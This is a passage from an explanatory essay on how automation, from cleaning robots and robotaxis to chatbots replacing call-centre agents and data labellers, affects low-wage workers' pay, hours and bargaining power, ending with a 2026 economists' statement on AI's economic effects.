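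The Brazilian results are a reason to avoid rules that drive contractors out altogether. Data-work companies also recruit many young people who have never had a formal job, and may assess them better than a distant client would. If the contractors left, these young people could lose a way into formal work. The displaced guards' experience is a reason to require severance pay when a contract ends. Such a rule would have helped the 1,108 people at Sama who received notice.

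Mexican employers could withhold profit-sharing without losing many workers because few considered it when choosing a job. Data workers have a similar problem: they often can't assess unpaid waiting, rejected tasks and slow payment until they have done the work. A law that made platforms show what people had actually earned per hour on similar tasks could help workers in any country, because the platform controls what all of them see before they accept a task. The law wouldn't set minimum pay, but it would make low pay harder for requesters to hide.

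## Will machines take over the menial work too?

Any rule that raises a cleaner's pay also makes a cleaning robot a better buy. An employer gains by automating when the machine costs less than the wages it saves:

C < w × h

The machine costs the employer C a year, including repairs, and saves h paid hours in that year. An hour of the worker's time costs the employer w. The break-even wage is C/h, and if w is below it, keeping the worker is cheaper.

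### A cleaning robot at two wages

Suppose a contractor can rent a floor-scrubbing robot for $10,000 a year. In a large office building, it replaces three hours of mopping a night, 300 nights a year, or 900 hours. Someone has to spend 20 minutes a night filling its tank and freeing it from chair legs, so it saves 800 hours, and renting it breaks even when cleaners cost $12.50 an hour. If they cost $15, the robot saves $12,000 in wages and the contractor gains $2,000 a year, but if they cost $10, it saves only $8,000 and the contractor loses $2,000.

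Neither building can do without cleaners, because the robot doesn't empty bins or scrub toilets. In the first building they just get fewer hours.

The bank in the earlier example would have gained $4,400 a year from this robot when it paid its own cleaners $18 an hour. A contractor that pays them $15 would gain less than half of that. Outsourcing can therefore delay automation, because a firm that already has cheaper workers saves less by replacing them. But the delay lasts only while robots stay expensive. If the rent fell to $6,000, the break-even wage would be $7.50, and the cleaners paid $10 would lose hours too.

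Automation can also slow its own spread by lowering wages. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) takes this point from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo and defines the saving on each task as the wage minus the cost of the machine. Workers who lose their jobs look for others and push wages down, so the next firm saves less by automating. If cleaners replaced by robots in the first buildings pushed the going rate from $15 to $12, robots would no longer pay for themselves in other buildings. The remaining cleaners would keep their jobs because their wages had fallen. Machines would then hold down the pay of a working underclass without replacing it, at least until the wage reached the legal minimum.

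### Do higher wages bring machines?

*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Seamans and three co-authors, compares similar American factories on opposite sides of state borders, where minimum wages differ. It uses import records from 1992 to 2021 to identify which factories bought robots. A 10 percent higher minimum wage made a factory about 8 percent more likely to adopt them. If 50 factories in 1,000 would have adopted robots anyway, about 54 would do so at the higher wage. In NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, Seamans says the finding is a reason to help workers retrain and doesn't mean that minimum wages are harmful in themselves.

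Freeman, Liu and colleagues found in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China* that higher minimum wages led firms to buy more robots between 2001 and 2012, especially in industries with a lot of routine work. The firms that bought robots then employed more people, though some of those jobs may have shifted from competitors. But in Türkiye, a 33.5 percent rise in the minimum wage in 2016 had no clear effect on robot purchases.

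Factories have used robots for decades, but a hotel facing higher wages may find that nobody sells a machine that can make a bed. Farm work resembles cleaning more closely, because much of it is manual and migrants do a large share of it. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, excluding almost half a million seasonal farm workers from Mexico, in order to improve conditions for American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) found that Americans' farm wages and employment hardly changed, and that growers turned to machines. California tomato growers switched to mechanical harvesters within a few years.

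American farms can hire foreign seasonal workers on H-2A visas if they pay a special minimum wage, which in 2024 averaged 60 percent above the ordinary minimum. Valencia (2025), in *Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state lines. Where the visa wage was 1 percent higher, the value of farm machinery was 1.2 percent higher, but farms had no more machines and employed just as many people. They seem to have bought better machines without cutting jobs. However, the visa wage is based on the region's average farm wage the year before, so a region where farming was doing well could have had both higher wages and newer machinery.

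Higher wages don't guarantee that a machine will be available to do the work. *Immigration Reform and Implications for the US Fruit Industry* (Charlton, 2026) reports that American growers are trying harder to mechanise as wages rise, but that people still do many tasks in fruit growing by hand. Much of the adjustment has come through trade. Choices' *Trump Migration and Agriculture* reports that American imports of fruit and vegetables rose by more than 500 percent in three decades. Imports can't replace office cleaning, so an office owner has to pay more for it, buy a robot or accept dirtier floors.

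### Robotaxis

Waymo had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from California's regulator, which show 1.53 million rides in the state that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier. The service still needs remote staff, who helped a car about four times for every 100 rides.

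Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles without a passenger. Waymo pays for those miles, whereas Uber's drivers bear the cost of their own empty miles and waiting. This gives human drivers an advantage in the cost comparison, but at their own expense.

In June 2026 Uber warned that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time and the car is on the road for most of the day. It also reports that drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. Eight months before the warning, an Uber executive predicted that more people would work for the company as self-driving cars spread, according to Semafor.

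Uber also has a commercial reason for its warning. Robotaxi companies with their own apps, such as Waymo, could take its customers, so it wants cities to favour "hybrid" networks in which robotaxis and human drivers share an app. Uber says that drivers' earnings have held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, which already have such networks. Data from Gridwise, which makes an app for drivers, cast doubt on this. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reports that hourly pay fell by 3.8 to 6.9 percent in a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, while it rose by 1 percent in places without robotaxis.

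Over two years, drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32 percent in five robotaxi cities and by 2.56 percent nationwide, according to Gridwise Analytics' *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* (2026). In the robotaxi cities, the platforms partly compensated drivers by taking a smaller percentage of fares and nearly tripling bonuses per trip, perhaps because they needed to keep both passengers and drivers. Gridwise cautions that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

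Automation's harm to platform drivers is easy to miss, the columnist Sarah O'Connor writes in *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (The Irish Times, 2026). Economists usually look for lost jobs, but these drivers have no employer to dismiss them, so they get fewer trips and earn less instead. Drivers in Los Angeles, for example, have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026).

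O'Connor sees platform work as a safety net for people who can't find a formal job. China relies on this safety net most. While construction slumped and factories automated, the number of Chinese couriers and ride drivers grew by 10 million in two years, to 53 million in 2025. In June 2026 the head of one of the country's biggest online retailers said robots would sooner or later replace its 700,000 delivery workers. If that happens across the industry, people who took up deliveries after losing a factory job will need another way to earn a living.

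Machines won't take over menial work everywhere at once. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2025 that the United States would have about 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, with about 8 percent of the ride market (Fortune, 2026). If each did the work of four drivers, together they would do the work of 140,000 people, most of whom work part-time. Drivers also do work besides driving, such as helping passengers who can't manage a folding wheelchair alone. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks people forget this part of the job.

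Companies may also keep human drivers as a reserve for busy hours. If a city needs 100 cars on an ordinary afternoon and 300 when a concert ends, a company that bought 300 robotaxis would leave 200 idle most of the day. It would do better to buy about 100 and call on human drivers for the peak. Piore's warehouse used agency workers in much the same way. The drivers would still have work, but less of it and at less convenient times.

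Uber warns that guaranteeing drivers higher pay could backfire. A robotaxi company saves more by replacing drivers in cities with such guarantees, so it may go to those cities first. This follows from the cost condition, and the factory evidence supports it, but nobody has shown that robotaxi companies choose cities this way. Uber also has an interest in making this argument, since it has often opposed such guarantees.

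### Robots that clean and carry

Cleaning robots are an established product, but there are few of them compared with human cleaners. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted sales of just over 25,000 professional cleaning robots worldwide in 2024, about a third more than the year before. The United States alone has more than 2 million janitors. Most of these robots scrub or vacuum open floors in places such as airports and supermarkets, the cleaning work that needs the least adaptation.

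Humanoid robots are being built to do the rest. Agility Robotics' Digit, one of the first in paid use, started moving plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia in 2024. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved 100,000 of them there. Over about 370 working days, that is 270 crates a day, which a person moving one a minute would finish in four and a half hours. The count doesn't show whether Digit was cheaper than a person.

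In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for homes, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with remote operators to help with chores it hadn't learned. At $18 an hour, $499 buys nearly 28 hours of a cleaner's time. The consultant whose flat takes three hours a week needs 13 hours a month, which costs $234, so the cleaner is the better deal unless the robot also does the laundry and the dishes. Both examples are a year old, and a cheaper or more capable robot would change these calculations.

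### Call centres and labelling

Low pay does much less to protect jobs from software, which costs little to run once it exists. An agent in Manila who costs $6 an hour and answers six customers an hour costs $1 a customer. If a chatbot can answer each one for 20 cents, the agent would have to work for $1.20 an hour to compete.

The best research so far concerns software that helps agents. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines. About 1,600 received an AI assistant that suggested replies, and the rest were the comparison group. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems an hour, and beginners improved most. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100, so employment falls unless customers ask for more help or the client moves more work to the Philippines.

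The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in 2025, when its trade association put the workforce at about 1.9 million. In India, hiring had nearly stopped. Reuters reported in October 2025 that call centres and similar firms there had added fewer than 17,000 workers in each of the previous two years, compared with 177,000 in 2021–22. The 2021–22 figure came from the pandemic boom, so AI may explain only part of the drop. Chatbots have improved a great deal since these counts.

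Models have already taken over simple labelling. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli had ChatGPT and workers on Mechanical Turk sort tweets and news articles by topic and opinion. ChatGPT was more accurate on average and cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. Developers now also use models to rate other models' answers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general data workers and said it would hire many more specialists. RTÉ has reported that TikTok was laying off hundreds of people as it moved to AI moderation.

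AI is taking over small freelance jobs too. O'Connor reports that Fiverr blamed a fall in demand partly on AI automating simple tasks, and that Upwork lost business in contracts worth $500 or less. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the fields most exposed to chatbots. Education, experience and ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired in those fields, while the hourly rate became a better one. Freelancers who still find work there compete more on price, much as labellers do.

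### When nobody needs the worker

If robots can keep an office's floors presentable for a month, the landlord can wait out a cleaners' strike. The cleaners can still appeal to voters or to the landlord's conscience, but refusing to work no longer gives them leverage.

American dockworkers bargained over automation while they still had the power to do so. In 1960 the West Coast union let employers bring in machines in return for job guarantees and money for early retirement. In October 2024 East Coast dockworkers struck for three days and won a 62 percent raise over six years, and the final contract limited automation. Cleaners would find it much harder to make such a bargain, because a contractor can replace a cleaner by the next evening, while few employers can replace a port's workforce at short notice.

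Rideshare drivers in Atlanta have turned to politicians for help. A strike might simply send passengers to Waymo. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the drivers' union asked the city council to charge 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride and spend the money on training and grants for displaced drivers. The sums involved are modest so far. A $1 fee on all of Waymo's California rides in September would have raised about $1.5 million, or $15 each for 100,000 drivers.

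Partial automation can give the remaining workers more bargaining power, but only if they are hard to replace. The 34 remote operators in the earlier example keep 1,000 robots running, so a strike would idle a lot of expensive machinery. Their employer could prepare for a strike by training replacements in another country.

### New work and cheaper goods

In the past, new kinds of work have made up for the jobs machines took. David Autor and his co-authors found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. New jobs in this century include drone pilot and data labeller. But a new job can also disappear quickly. Models took over the simplest forms of data labelling, for example, within about a decade.

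The new work created by automation often goes to people other than those it displaces. Uber expects robotaxis to create jobs in maintenance and remote operation, but too few for most displaced drivers. O'Connor makes the same point about companies like Mercor, which hire lawyers and bankers to train models. Older menial jobs may still grow. TelecomLive's *AI's white-collar gig economy is booming. Can it last?* cites World Economic Forum forecasts that farm workers, delivery drivers and construction workers will be among the fastest-growing occupations until 2030.

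Automation can also make workers richer by increasing output. If output is 100 and workers get 60 percent of it, they have 60. If machines raise output to 120 and the workers' share falls to 55 percent, they have 66. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that in a competitive economy, the workers' share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages. The paper estimates that the share is above that level now, but adds that inequality may rise and wages may fall in some sectors.

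People can gain on average while a worker who loses their wage ends up worse off. If robotaxis cut the fare from $20 to $12, a driver who loses $200 a week would need to take 25 rides a week as a passenger to save that much. Fares haven't yet fallen like that, and Uber concedes that self-driving cars don't make travel cheaper today.

*The AI Layoff Trap* adds a reason why firms may automate more than is good for them. Suppose a worker who loses a $100 wage would have spent it equally at ten firms, including the employer, and a machine does the work for $95. The employer saves $5 and loses $10 in sales, which reduces its profit by perhaps $2. The other nine firms lose the remaining $90 in sales. Each firm gains by automating, but if they all do it, they may have too few customers. The argument is weaker if the machine's owners spend their extra income, or if the government taxes it and supports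 the people who lost their wages.

### From an underclass to a periphery

Only a government with jurisdiction over the income can use that last remedy. For that reason, Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, people who fear a "permanent underclass" in America are worrying about the wrong people. He accepts their premises for the sake of argument, including that American developers take most of the gains. Even then, Americans can vote for a government that taxes the developers, limits automation or stops AI development altogether, an option that citizens of the 193 countries without a leading AI developer don't have.

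These countries would feel the disruption even if they used no AI themselves, because foreign competitors would produce more cheaply and undercut their exports. They might also get the best models late. Leicht points out that when Anthropic released a powerful model to selected organisations in April 2026, the first list included none outside the United States. A single two-month delay matters little, but it could matter a good deal if every new model arrives late.

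Leicht uses the word "periphery" because life there might go on improving. Factories would still run and incomes might grow, but much more slowly than in the countries that lead in AI. Eventually the rest of the world would have little to offer those countries and no say in what they did. Leicht thinks protectionism is the most likely way for this to happen. A government that shuts out American AI to favour a weaker local product raises its own firms' costs. Those firms then can't compete abroad and need protection too.

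He advises middle-sized rich countries to offer land and electricity for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models. He also advises them to specialise in things AI can't easily replace, such as chip-making equipment, factory skills and tourism, and to copy Denmark's system, which lets employers dismiss workers easily but gives those workers generous benefits and retraining.

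The argument depends on the best models being much more useful than those a few months behind. That may be true in finance or cyber warfare, where one side's AI competes directly with the other's. A few months' lead matters less for menial work, because a chatbot doesn't need to be the best to answer questions about a lost parcel.

Leicht says little about poor countries, but his point about taxes applies especially to them. When a client replaces labellers in Nairobi with a model, Kenya loses their wages and the taxes on them, while the saving goes to companies in California. Sweden in Myrdal's day could tax the factories that automated and retrain the workers they no longer needed, but Kenya has little to tax in this case except what is left of its outsourcing industry. Kenyan office cleaners, though, may keep their jobs longer than Californian ones, because their wages are so far below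 the cost of a robot.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the economists Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

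The signatories agreed more on the danger than on a forecast. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". Daron Acemoglu also signed, though he has long doubted the larger claims about AI's effect on productivity. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that he thought AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on employment. Eight expected no change, five losses and three gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

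*We Must Act Now* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) reproduces a statement calling for incentives and institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". This would not be enough for menial workers. A machine that lets one cleaner do the work of two complements that cleaner, but at the next tender a rival contractor can offer to clean the same building in half the hours.
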